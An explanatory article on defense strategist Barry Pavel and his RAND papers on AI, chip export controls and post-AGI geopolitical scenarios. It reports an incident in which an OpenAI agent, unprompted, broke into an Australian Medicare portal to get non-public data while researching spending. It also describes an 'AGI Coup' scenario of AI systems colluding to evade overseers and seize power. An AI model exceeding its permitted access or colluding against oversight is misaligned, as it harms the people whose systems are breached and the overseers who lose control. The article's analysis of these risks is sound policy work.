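# Barry Pavel on AI, Emerging Technology and US National Security Strategy

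## Barry Pavel's career and strategy work before RAND

Barry Pavel is an American defense strategist and the lead author of two RAND publications, from 2023 and 2025, on how artificial intelligence could change the power of nations. RAND is a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. Before joining RAND, Pavel spent almost two decades at the Pentagon and on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. From 2022 he led RAND's National Security Research Division (NSRD). Anu Narayanan, who became acting director in February 2026, now holds the post permanently, as RAND (2026) announced on May 26. A defense strategist's view of AI matters because strategists help decide which threats a government plans for and which forces it buys, often ten or twenty years ahead, and if they fail to see that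 AI is changing who holds power, the mistake takes just as long to correct.

A few terms come up throughout the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Pavel and his coauthors used the term in 2025, is AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. Compute is the computing power, mainly advanced chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run AI models. Export controls are government limits on selling or supplying a technology to other countries, usually advanced AI chips in this debate. A nonstate actor is a company, group or individual that exerts power without being a government. The term covers both terrorist cells and giant chipmakers, and this breadth causes some of the difficulty in Pavel's work.

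### From force planning to the White House

Pavel, who comes from Philadelphia, earned a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics and economics at Brown University and then worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. He worked there on force planning, which involves determining how many and what kinds of units, ships and aircraft a given strategy requires. He then earned two master's degrees at Princeton, one in security studies and one in public affairs with a focus on international relations. He also consulted for the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that then advised Congress on technical questions.

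His main career was in the Pentagon's policy office, which turns a president's broad aims into guidance for the armed services. The Atlantic Council, the Washington think tank that later employed him, says he served there for almost eighteen years. That total must include his time at the White House, since the earliest Pentagon work the Council lists began in October 1993.

Under President Clinton, Pavel led work on the Defense Planning Guidance, which tells the services what to prepare and budget for, and on the defense planning for NATO's first round of enlargement after the Cold War. Later, as principal director for strategy, he played a leading role in the 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, a survey of strategy and forces that the Pentagon carried out every four years. He also worked on the realignment of US forces overseas and on the 2005 National Defense Strategy. Two smaller projects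 from this period, which ended in November 2006, bear more directly on his later writing about AI. After September 11, 2001, he worked on how to deter terrorist networks, which have no capital city to threaten. He also worked on a long-range planning method that accounted for "strategic shocks," events that could change the Defense Department's role in national security.

Pavel then served as chief of staff and principal deputy in the office of Michael Vickers, the assistant secretary responsible for special operations. The Atlantic Council's announcement of Pavel's hiring calls him "acting" principal deputy, but its later biography omits "acting." He helped Vickers make policy on equipping and using special operations, strategic and conventional forces, and developed the department's first strategy for deterring cyberattacks.

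From October 2008 to July 2010, Pavel was senior director for defense policy and strategy on the NSC staff, under George W. Bush and then Barack Obama. He oversaw four Pentagon reviews for the White House, covering defense as a whole, nuclear weapons, missile defense and space. He also led five of the Obama administration's first eight Presidential Study Directives, which ordered agencies to review a policy, and contributed to the 2010 National Security Strategy. These credits come from an employer's biography, and many people contribute to official strategies, so "led" may overstate his role.

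### The Scowcroft Center

The Atlantic Council hired Pavel to direct its International Security Program and become the first director of the Brent Scowcroft Center on International Security, which it planned to launch in May 2012. The center, later called the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, is named after the retired general who was national security adviser to Presidents Ford and George H. W. Bush.

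The center did long-range forecasting from early on. In December 2013 its Strategic Foresight Initiative held a two-day forum on "Harnessing Disruption," where many panelists discussed how technology empowers individuals (Atlantic Council, 2013). Pavel told the audience that the previous year's forum, on global trends to 2030, had crashed both the Council's website and the CIA's, according to the Atlantic Council's transcript. In November 2014 the Atlantic Council announced that the center had taken on a project to bring writers, illustrators and film directors into planning for future wars.

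### A strategy for a world of states and others

The word "harness" carried over into the center's most ambitious paper. In *Dynamic Stability*, Pavel, Engelke and Ward (2015) proposed that the United States stop trying to resist every change in the world and use the largest ones to its own advantage. Peter Engelke was a historian and senior fellow at the center, and Alex Ward, whose name follows the word "with" on the cover, was an assistant director there. The Council published the paper on April 22, 2015, as the first in a series that Pavel edited, and issued a second edition in March 2016.

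Pavel and colleagues start from the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 settlement from which scholars conventionally date the system of sovereign states. For more than 350 years, states were by far the dominant actors in world politics. Pavel and colleagues now see power shifting between states, from the West to the East and South, and cite an Asian Development Bank projection that Asia's share of world output would double from 26 percent in 2011 to 52 percent in 2050. They also see power moving from states to everyone else, as higher incomes, better education and cheaper technology give individuals and small groups abilities that only governments and large corporations used to have. They call the result a "Westphalian-Plus" world, in which governments have to deal with companies, cities, charities, protest movements and terrorists as well as other governments.

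Governments in such a world have fewer ways to act, more people can frustrate them, and it is no longer obvious who gets a say in writing the rules. The paper's best example is 3D printing. Someone can scan an object and instantly send the file abroad, where a printer makes a copy to the same specifications. Customs officers never see the object, so they cannot enforce national rules on patents, counterfeits or weapons at the border. The same problem applies to trained AI models, though the paper does not take the example that far. A model is also a file, and once its developer has published it, export controls on chips cannot undo the release.

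Since 1945 Washington had made stability in key regions its first goal. Pavel and his colleagues keep that goal but doubt that resisting change can achieve it, because the trends are too large to stop and rigid institutions fail when power shifts. Their example is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up partly out of frustration that the United States was unwilling to reform voting at the International Monetary Fund to reflect China's economic weight. Washington then forced a confrontation over which countries would join the bank and publicly lost it in March 2015, which did some damage to its relations with European allies. The paper's title borrows a term from engineering, where a dynamically stable object returns to steady motion after a disturbance.

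The authors' optimism also depends on the premise that the changes favor the United States. A country built on immigration, with companies, universities and charities active worldwide, should do well when power depends on connections. China has population and money, but they think these translate less easily into this kind of power because its government distrusts foreign culture and it lacks strong alliances.

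Their advice comes under four headings:

- **Adjust the system.** International institutions should change as power shifts, so that they survive.
- **Play a "multilevel game."** Washington should take private groups and foreign publics as seriously as foreign ministries, practicing "streetcraft" alongside statecraft.
- **Build coalitions.** These should include companies, cities and foundations as well as allied states.
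- **Cultivate agility, resiliency and transparency.** Resiliency here is the capacity to absorb a blow from abroad and recover quickly, an idea Pavel would take up again when writing about AI.

The advice on coalitions is the most clearly relevant to AI. The authors observe that private firms own 80 to 90 percent of the infrastructure in cyberspace and respond to most of the attacks on it, so a government cannot manage the domain alone. They mention a Microsoft proposal called "G20+20," a continuing dialogue between governments and the private sector, and complain that few effective arrangements of this kind exist.

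Pavel and his colleagues say little about AI itself. They name it in their executive summary, in a list with robotics, biotechnology, quantum computing and big data. As the technologies most likely to change the world, they discuss big data, 3D printing, robotics and biotechnology, and guess that biotechnology may matter most. Sequencing a human genome cost roughly $100 million in the early 2000s and around $1,000 by the time they wrote. As the price falls, far more people can experiment, which makes both an accidental catastrophe and a deliberate attack more likely. Pavel and his colleagues also think it dangerous to assume that technology in more hands leads to enlightenment, and cite the Islamic State's use of Twitter to recruit and intimidate.

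In most of these cases, power spreads because something gets cheap. Advanced AI only partly fits that pattern. Using a model can cost very little, but few companies can afford the compute to train the best ones, so those companies gain power before anyone else does. *Dynamic Stability* can account for this, since companies are nonstate actors, but it treats them mostly as partners for Washington to recruit and says little about the possibility that a company might hold a decisive technology before any government did. Pavel came closer to addressing that problem in the 2023 RAND paper, which treats companies and AI itself as actors.

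### Dobbins's objection

The sharpest criticism at the launch came from James Dobbins, who then worked at RAND and had been US special envoy for Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo. He said the paper's premises were exaggerated, according to the Atlantic Council's *Defining US Strategy for a World in Transition*. Dobbins argued that change had been faster fifty years earlier, and that computers had made less difference than electricity, telephones and the internal combustion engine. He also said that the United States had lost ground only to China, and that states in Europe, South America and Asia were doing fine. When Pavel asked whether the world was more dangerous than thirty, fifty or a hundred years before, Dobbins recalled hiding under a school desk during nuclear drills and said conflict had been declining for seventy years.

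If states are as strong as ever, half the case for a new strategy fails. The best reply is that Pavel and Engelke had claimed less than Dobbins thought. Pavel and colleagues expect states to remain the most powerful actors for some time, and they note, in support of Dobbins's side, that governments turned the printing press, the telegraph, the railroad and the airplane to their own purposes. Their argument depends only on some private groups now being able to do things that used to take a state. At the launch Pavel spoke of the power of nonstate actors "to take strategically significant action on a national or global scale," and gave bioterror and laboratory error as dangers. A count of wars would not show this change, because the world can grow more peaceful on average while the worst thing a small group could do gets worse.

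This saves the argument about nonstate actors, but only by relying on catastrophes that had not happened. The authors also never say how much power would have to shift before a government needed a different strategy. In 2015, Dobbins had the stronger argument about the pace of change. The paper's evidence against him is mainly Moore's Law, the long doubling trend in computing power, and an intelligence forecaster's remark that his team kept underestimating how fast things were moving. AI has since strengthened Pavel's case.

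### Deterrence, China and surprise

By 2021 Pavel was writing about technology mainly as an issue between great powers. In Defense One's *New Tech Will Erode Nuclear Deterrence. The US Must Adapt* (2021), he and Christian Trotti, an assistant director at the Scowcroft Center, argued that several technologies together could undo the logic of nuclear deterrence. The United States keeps nuclear weapons on bombers, land-based missiles and submarines so that no first strike can destroy them all. Pavel and Trotti wrote that better air defenses could find and shoot down bombers, hypersonic missiles guided by radar satellites could hit land-based missiles before launch, and swarms of underwater drones, with many more sensors and faster data processing, could track submarines. They argued that an attacker who also blinded American command systems with cyberattacks could use missile defenses to stop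 whatever the United States fired back.

AI is one item on Pavel and Trotti's list, and they make no separate argument about it. They advised the Pentagon to keep modernizing all three kinds of nuclear force and to replace its nuclear-only review with one that also covered non-nuclear technologies. They also made the much larger claim that the first country to master these tools in combination "may become the next military and geopolitical hegemon." Their evidence supports the broader review better than it supports this claim. A disarming strike needs every part to work at once, and they wrote that no such capability yet existed and that the three forces would not all come under threat simultaneously in the next decade. One of their examples, a radar that uses quantum physics to detect stealth aircraft, rests on a Chinese defense company's claim to have built a prototype.

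Pavel and Trotti (2022), in *How the U.S. Can Deter Chinese Aggression into the Next Decade*, described a more specific role for AI. China, they wrote, was investing in AI, cloud computing and data analytics to speed up command, in line with its idea of "intelligentized" warfare, and in drone swarms and ships to gain mass. They thought the United States could very well lose a war that grew out of a crisis over Taiwan. They recommended that it "compete by cost" by buying large numbers of cheap, expendable systems instead of a few expensive ones, and by finding new ways to work with the innovative firms that make them. They thought how China combined its technologies mattered more than any single one, and did not expect one alone to be decisive.

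In a shorter piece, the Atlantic Council's *FastTake* (2021), Pavel and Ronald Marks, a former CIA official, wrote that the decentralized United States was having trouble with the new industrial revolution and that centralized China was handling it more easily. This fits poorly with the optimism of 2015, which treated openness and variety as the American advantage. Both judgments could be true if an open society is better at inventing things and a centralized one is better at directing their use, but Pavel and Marks did not try to reconcile them.

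They complained mainly that the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment contained nothing Washington did not already know, and said future editions should include informed speculation about how the country might be surprised. Their examples were a Chinese digital currency that successfully challenged the dollar and an internet split into national blocs. Pavel was soon in a position to assign researchers to this problem, which the Pentagon had earlier faced as "strategic shocks". In September 2022, Aviation Week's *New Positions, Promotions, Honors And Elections, Sept. 12, 2022* (2022) listed him as RAND's new vice president and director of NSRD.

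## The 2023 RAND paper: who controls AI and what governments can do

On November 3, 2023, a little over a year after Pavel joined, RAND published *AI and Geopolitics*, the first of two papers on AI for which he is lead author. In it, Pavel, Ivana Ke and six colleagues ask who might control the development of AI and what governments can do about the consequences. The paper does not distinguish Pavel's views from his co-authors'.

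They wrote four scenarios for the near future, each with a different party in control, and asked technologists, policymakers and scholars to criticize them. They drew their findings and recommendations from these conversations. They do not report how many people they consulted or who those people were, so a reader cannot tell how many experts were behind the "consensus" they describe. They also attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Such conversations can expose the weak points in a scenario, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is.

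### Four answers to who controls AI

In the scenario closest to conditions in 2023, American companies lead AI development. The U.S. government believes that free markets advance technology fastest, so it lets companies develop AI without regulation that would change their behavior. Companies direct almost all the research money, most technical talent goes to Silicon Valley, and officials understand the technology less well than the engineers do. The government waits for someone to invent what it needs and then hopes to buy it. Companies keep collecting their customers' data aggressively, and disinformation remains widespread on social media.

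In another scenario, the US government takes control of AI because it fears a catastrophe, perhaps together with allies such as the United Kingdom. Through nationalization and regulation, these governments gain a monopoly over computing resources, data centers, advanced algorithms and talent, and they run AI development much as the US ran the Manhattan Project. Pavel and colleagues warn that other governments might start their own programs for fear of being left behind, which could lead to an arms race, and that the economies of countries that could not keep up would suffer.

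The "Chinese surprise" begins with a breakthrough by Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, after policymakers in the democracies have spent years playing down China's progress. Government funding and data from a huge population make the breakthrough possible, along with "military-civil fusion," the policy under which Chinese companies, universities and government bodies share resources. American leaders then worry that China has gained a military advantage. The experts thought such a Chinese breakthrough highly unlikely.

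In the final scenario, governments, companies, universities and civil society groups form a consortium. Many governments fund it, the members share data and computing resources, and international bodies set standards for responsible use. The economy grows while the members test AI systems for safety. Pavel and his colleagues do not explain why rival governments and companies would agree to this.

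In all four scenarios, someone controls AI, which fits badly with the paper's findings. The authors conclude that the ability to build powerful AI applications will spread widely, and that AI might itself become an actor in world politics. A scenario in which nobody controls AI would have fit these conclusions better, but they did not write one for the experts to criticize.

### From the spread of AI to resilience

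Pavel and his colleagues base their policy argument on how easily AI crosses borders. Computing power is growing, developers are making models more efficient, and free software tools are improving, so more people can build powerful systems, which they will use for both wonderful and terrible things. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Pavel and his colleagues see no such chokepoint in AI. They write that data and computing power are "widely available to companies large and small," and that nobody can reliably predict where the next big advance will come from. Governments also make rules slowly and cannot match what companies pay for talent.

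Pavel and his co-authors conclude that denial, or keeping a dangerous technology out of others' hands, will fail if governments rely on it alone. They therefore argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, or limiting the harm a technology does once it has spread.

The authors state this conclusion in a weak form, that strategies "aimed solely at denial" will not work, and a strong form, that regulation cannot contain AI at all. The weak form leaves room for strict controls as one part of a policy. It also fits the paper's other advice better, since the authors suggest controlling the spread of certain highly capable models and object to hardware controls only because these "will not be enough" in the long run.

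They think resilience will probably matter most in biosecurity. They also want governments to counter cyberattacks, strengthen democracy against manipulation, and prepare emergency responses to attacks by states and smaller groups. This would take new capabilities or a larger role for existing bodies such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks and infrastructure.

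To influence the companies that build AI, the authors propose:

- uniform liability rules that make clear when a developer is responsible for harm
- requirements for how AI should be assessed
- publicly owned data sets for research
- challenge grants for socially beneficial uses
- economic incentives for companies, in exchange for more government influence over how they use AI

They also want governments and leading companies to develop forecasting tools, wargames and strategic plans together, so that both are better prepared for unexpected catastrophes.

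The proposal to trade incentives for influence follows the thinking in *Dynamic Stability*, and it works only if the companies need what the government offers. The authors write that AI companies already have "vast investment funds," so a government might have to offer large incentives for modest influence. Liability rules avoid this problem because companies cannot refuse them.

Pavel and colleagues briefly discuss extinction, which they call the extreme danger, and give the example of an AI-designed virus that spreads easily, evades detection and destroys civilization. They consider the threat to democratic government, if AIs gain power over people, less dire but still a considerable worry. Even without either outcome, authoritarian governments, terrorists and criminal groups could use AI to spread disinformation and manipulate public opinion. Pavel and colleagues do not estimate how likely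 any of this is, and they argue that governments need new rules whether or not AI could end humanity.

Extinction is nevertheless the hardest case for their policy because it allows no recovery, whereas a country can prepare to recover faster from a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign. Better vaccines and hospitals might keep an epidemic from becoming that bad, but a virus that evades detection would leave little time for them to help, so the case for denial is strongest against the worst danger the authors name. They also predict that humanity will "muddle through," as it has with other transformative technologies, but they do not explain how that fits with a danger humanity might not survive.

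### Chips as a chokepoint

The claim that AI has no obvious input to control was already doubtful when RAND published it. The United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The paper is also inconsistent on this point. In the takeover scenario, the US government gains its monopoly by seizing computing resources and data centers, which it could not do if these were everywhere. Elsewhere, it describes companies "with vast computing resources" as leading frontier development.

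Using a published model is cheap, but few companies can afford to train one of the most capable models. This distinction resolves most of the contradiction. The paper's argument is right about the spread of existing models, but the paper extends it to frontier training, where it is much weaker.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is a test of what governments can do to control AI. Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips had been renting them in data centers abroad and using them over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, said it issued the rule to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide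 "significant" computing power, roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips or more, to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a license.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has released a major model about every six months and expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Computing power inside China could not make up the shortfall, according to a Taiwanese news report by 陳 (2026), *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*. If computing power were as widely available as Pavel and colleagues wrote, Moonshot could change suppliers.

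This evidence is limited because the sources were describing, a week after the rule took effect, what Moonshot expected to happen if it lost all access abroad. Access to chips is also not the only constraint on Chinese developers, since private American companies were practicing denial alongside the government. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has already missed the planned November release of its next flagship model. One of the sources in The Business Times blamed this partly on measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one.

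The history of the controls also gives the paper's argument a good deal of support. After four years of restrictions, Chinese companies were still building models that competed with American ones. One way around the controls was to rent chips abroad. According to The Business Times, the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. Buying through foreign subsidiaries may have been another. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 BIS had to clarify that chips for Chinese companies' units abroad also needed licenses, although the requirement dated from 2023. Smuggling is a third, and the November rule adds license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might divert chips to China. Moonshot has rented more computing power in Europe, according to 陳, although the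 new rule also covers data centers there.

Washington has not been consistent either. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The November rule was strict about chips, but it also removed a control on exporting certain trained models. The Biden administration had issued that control in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Pavel and colleagues had suggested this kind of control on highly capable models.

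Controlling chips can therefore restrict access to AI, but only imperfectly. The 2023 paper was wrong that AI has no obvious input to control, and Pavel's 2025 report treated chip controls as a policy tool. The paper was right that denial alone would fail, because a control that delays a competitor by six months does not contain the technology. But it underestimates the value of the delay. Governments need years to improve biosecurity and secure old computer systems, and slowing the spread of the most capable models gives them some of that time.

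### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Pavel and colleagues also argue that AI could become a geopolitical actor, with "motives and objectives" quite different from those of governments and companies. A June 2026 break-in at an Australian government website is a useful case for judging this claim.

OpenAI had asked one of its internal agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It had found a way to make the server carry out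 instructions without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. They waited until September 10 to tell the Australian government, when they emailed an address for public tips. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

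The case for calling the agent an actor rests on the break-in. Information Age reports no instruction to hack anything. After one attempt failed, the agent tried another target and found a weakness there. Unlike an ordinary faulty product, which fails at its task, the agent pursued its task by means that OpenAI later apologized for. The company apparently took weeks to notice, so nobody there was controlling the agent in any practical sense while it was inside the portal.

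Still, the agent was pursuing OpenAI's goal, and nothing in the published account suggests that it sought anything beyond information on medical spending or tried to keep its access. Australia also treated the breach as the company's responsibility. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." His government accepted recommendations that included considering a new "failure to prevent" offense, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The offense would apply to a company whose model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. It was unclear in November whether the breach had broken any existing law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's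 breach* (2026).

The breach therefore looks more like the result of a dangerous product and a careless company than the work of a new kind of actor. Better evidence for the paper's claim would be an AI system that pursued a goal its developer had not given it, persisted when people tried to stop it, and forced governments to deal with the system itself. Australia had to deal only with OpenAI. The distinction matters for policy because a government can fine or prosecute a company, and treating AI as an independent actor could give the company an excuse.

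Australia's response does support the paper's recommendations. The country plans a regulator, independent safety assessments and rapid reporting of incidents. The possible new offense would go further than the liability rules that Pavel and colleagues proposed. The unread email also shows how much resilience depends on ordinary administration, such as who checks an inbox and how often.

### Small models and large budgets

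The authors argue for funding universities partly because some experts believe the next AI breakthrough could come from smaller models with new designs. Their only cited source is an April 2023 Wired article about the OpenAI chief executive's view that the age of giant models was over. If that view was right, "modest resources" for academics could produce significant advances, and controls on computing power would matter less.

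By 2026, developers were investing heavily in scale. Even Moonshot, from a Chinese industry known for building models cheaply, arranged to buy $150 million worth of computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia, then canceled the deal, according to a report by The Information that 陳 relays. That was a single contract, and the leading American developers spend far more. Z.AI's delayed flagship has about three trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training.

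Z.AI also provides the best evidence for the opposing view. In November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. A better design can evidently save a lot of computing, but few universities could afford to train a model with 750 billion parameters. Low costs at Chinese companies also don't show that small budgets are enough for a breakthrough, because some of the savings came from distillation, which works only after someone else has paid to train a more capable model.

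A new idea could still start in a small experiment, which is all Pavel and colleagues claimed. But the company best placed to exploit it would probably already have the chips to test it at full scale. Grants to universities may therefore produce good ideas without changing who controls the most capable AI.

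## The 2025 RAND report: eight futures after artificial general intelligence

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), Pavel's second RAND paper on AI, describes eight worlds that AGI might produce and the assumptions behind each. It focuses on how many parties can build the most capable systems. Four of the seven authors had also worked on the 2023 paper. The team wrote the new paper for RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which Pavel did not run, and RAND paid for it from donations and operating income. They assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and examine the consequences for the United States.

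### How they built the scenarios

The team began with academic papers but found little theory, so it added statements by companies, technologists and journalists. It drafted several futures and sorted them by whether governments controlled AGI. In the "New Renaissance," AGI develops under strict controls and drives scientific discovery. In the "Corked Bottle," fear of the risks stops development. In the other drafts, control fails, and power passes to AGI itself, to one country or alliance, or to nonstate actors in a "neo-medieval" world of weak states.

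Next they held 26 confidential interviews of about an hour each with AI researchers and writers on geopolitics, some of them former policymakers. They asked each person which draft was most likely, which was best and what was missing. They also asked what would happen if private companies led and Washington struggled to keep up, or if Washington nationalized computing power. Both questions resemble scenarios from 2023. The team then revised the drafts into the final eight.

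The interviews changed how the authors sorted the futures. Experts repeatedly brought up the number of AGI developers. Many thought that a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, and that a world with many would give untrustworthy actors access to the technology. They also disliked treating the outcome as a simple American win or loss. The final scenarios therefore vary by centralization (whether one actor or many develop AGI) and by who gains power as a result.

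The final set of scenarios leaves out the New Renaissance. The closest remaining scenario, a coalition of democracies, counts as a success because the United States and its allies pull ahead of their rivals. An axis that measures national power cannot represent a future in which everyone is better off and nobody gets ahead. The report also omits which draft the interviewees thought most likely, although every interviewee was asked.

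### Assumption-based planning

Pavel and colleagues took inspiration from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND researchers set out in 1993. A planner lists the assumptions a plan depends on, then chooses signposts, which are observable events that would show an assumption starting to fail. For example, a plan to defend an island might depend on a neighboring country lending its airfields. The election of an unfriendly government in that country would be a signpost, and the planner would know to look for other airfields before a war began.

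Pavel and his colleagues apply this method to imagined futures instead of plans. They tell a short story about each future and then discuss what would have to be true for it to happen. They identify the assumptions well but do not turn them into a list of signposts, so a policymaker would have to work out what to watch for.

The report selects futures for their impact, not their likelihood. A small chance of an enormous loss can justify preparing for it, and planners tend to dismiss what they have never seen. The report quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on this habit of confusing "the unfamiliar with the improbable." This is a sound reason to include unlikely futures, but it doesn't help in choosing among them, since a government with a limited budget would treat a one-in-ten chance of war over AI very differently from a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

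### The eight futures

| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Who gains power | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Companies and labs in several countries | The United States and its allies | AGI helps attack and defense about equally, and allies together keep chips from rivals |
| 2. Cold War 2 | The United States and China | China, which draws roughly level | AGI stays expensive, but neither country can deny it to the other |
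| 3. The Wild Frontier | Almost anyone | Companies, criminals and other nonstate actors | AGI is cheap and easy to build, and controls fail |
| 4. The Corked Bottle | A few countries | Nobody | An early accident frightens governments into a treaty |
| 5. The New '90s | American companies under government control | The United States | AI favors attackers, and Washington can keep rivals out |
| 6. Authoritarian Advantage | China in the lead | China | AGI suits authoritarian governments better than democracies |
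| 7. The AGI Coup | A few companies | The AGI systems themselves | Developers cannot control AGI systems, which work together |
| 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States in the lead | Nobody | China fears falling behind for good and turns to force |

The Wild Frontier covers a possibility missing from the 2023 paper by Pavel and colleagues, in which somebody controlled AI in every scenario. The AGI Coup develops that paper's suggestion that AI might become a geopolitical actor.

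Some of the labels fit loosely. Cold War 2 "empowers" China only in the sense that the United States loses a clear lead. Development has supposedly halted in the Corked Bottle, but both powers secretly keep working after signing a treaty, so the treaty only slows them down. The AGI Coup is grouped with the futures that have one leading developer, but its scenario depends on several companies racing each other and several AGI systems conspiring.

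### Expensive AGI and cheap AGI

The cost of building AGI helps determine which futures in the table could happen. If AGI continues to need huge data centers, scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, only large companies and rich states can build it, which leaves both Cold War 2 and the Corked Bottle possible. In both, the United States and China lead AGI development and distrust each other. They race in Cold War 2, but in the Corked Bottle a bad accident comes early enough for governments to act, and the two countries sign a treaty that restricts AGI and lets inspectors monitor data centers. High costs make the treaty workable because inspectors can find a few enormous buildings.

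If a better method made AGI cheap to build, inspectors would have too many sites to check, chip controls would stop very few people, and the Wild Frontier would become the most plausible of the three. Only some developers would take safety seriously, and governments would face automated cyberattacks, sudden job losses and malfunctioning systems all at once.

The Wild Frontier could still emerge even if AGI is expensive to train. Pavel and colleagues note that a developer might publish a very powerful model, or thieves might steal it, and others would then need only enough money to run it. A government that wanted to avoid this future would have to monitor both training costs and how well companies guard their models.

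### Chip controls and alignment

Chip export controls can limit AGI development to fewer actors, but they don't determine who benefits. In the New '90s scenario, controls help keep foreign developers more than a year behind, and the United States becomes as dominant as it was after the Cold War. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, controls also work, but Chinese leaders decide that their country is being strangled. The authors compare these leaders to the Japanese leaders who attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 under American economic pressure. China might then threaten Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

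The same policy can therefore produce the best and worst futures for Washington, depending partly on what Chinese leaders believe. Pavel and colleagues recognize that a mistaken belief about AGI's importance could be enough to start a war. But they conclude that investing in American leadership is a "foundational strategy" for several of the good futures, and they do not say how large a lead would be safe, which is the hardest policy question their scenarios raise. They do suggest that China might hold back because it has nuclear weapons, unlike Japan in 1941, and depends heavily on world trade.

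Alignment, or making AI do what its developers intend, matters at least as much as centralization. If American developers succeed at it, a concentrated industry could produce the New '90s. If a few hasty companies fail at it, the same concentration could produce the AGI Coup. For the coup to happen, AGI systems would have to develop goals their developers never intended, human overseers would have to miss or tolerate this, and the systems would have to cooperate with each other and together be able to overthrow governments. The report cites some research for the earlier steps, including early evidence that language models can collude, but acknowledges that the last is difficult to assess. It also describes a quieter route, in which people hand over more and more decisions because AGI is efficient, and later find they cannot take them back.

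Authoritarian Advantage also depends on alignment, which the report treats too lightly. Dictators get bad advice because their subordinates are afraid to bring bad news. Pavel and his colleagues suggest that AGI could solve this problem, "being inherently loyal and presumably truthful." But nothing makes AGI inherently loyal, as their own coup scenario shows. Truthfulness may be even harder for such a government to achieve, because it would have to build a system that tells its leaders things officials are imprisoned for saying.

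By late 2026 nobody had shown that alignment would hold for more powerful systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on such systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

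### How much weight the scenarios can bear

The report acknowledges several weaknesses. Its axes affect each other, since cheap training makes it harder for one country to dominate and a frightened government may centralize development on purpose. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, who may overrate technical factors and underrate ordinary politics. The report does not claim to cover every possible future, and it makes no specific policy recommendations, though its conclusion comes close by favoring American leadership, strong alliances and better safety methods.

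The report's main finding is that centralization is "perhaps the most crucial factor", one that emerged consistently across the scenarios and interviews. But the scenarios were built around centralization, so its appearance in all eight is no evidence that it matters, and the report does not mention this problem. The interviews are better evidence, but the experts called centralization one critical factor among others. Alignment could have been an axis of its own, and the report says that it underlies every scenario.

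Some interviewees favored a "CERN for AI," modeled on the European physics laboratory, which would put AGI development in one international body. Others thought this would fail and wanted the United States and trusted partners to stay permanently ahead. Nearly all the interviewees feared that society would not withstand the changes, even if AGI did exactly what its developers wanted. This concern supports the 2023 paper's emphasis on resilience and implies that solving alignment would not be enough.

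Scenarios can help compare policies even without probabilities. Chip controls help the United States in two of the eight futures, fail in two others and help cause a war in a fifth. Protecting AI models from theft looks better. It helps preserve an American lead in the New '90s and removes one way the Wild Frontier could come about, and it would be less likely than chip controls to make China feel strangled. A policy that does well across many futures is worth pursuing even if nobody knows which one will happen. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take this approach for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their goal is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win the race, and the measures they recommend include making the AI industry more resilient.

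Other RAND researchers, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), reported in *Infinite Potential* on "Day After AGI," a series of exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to an AGI. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures.

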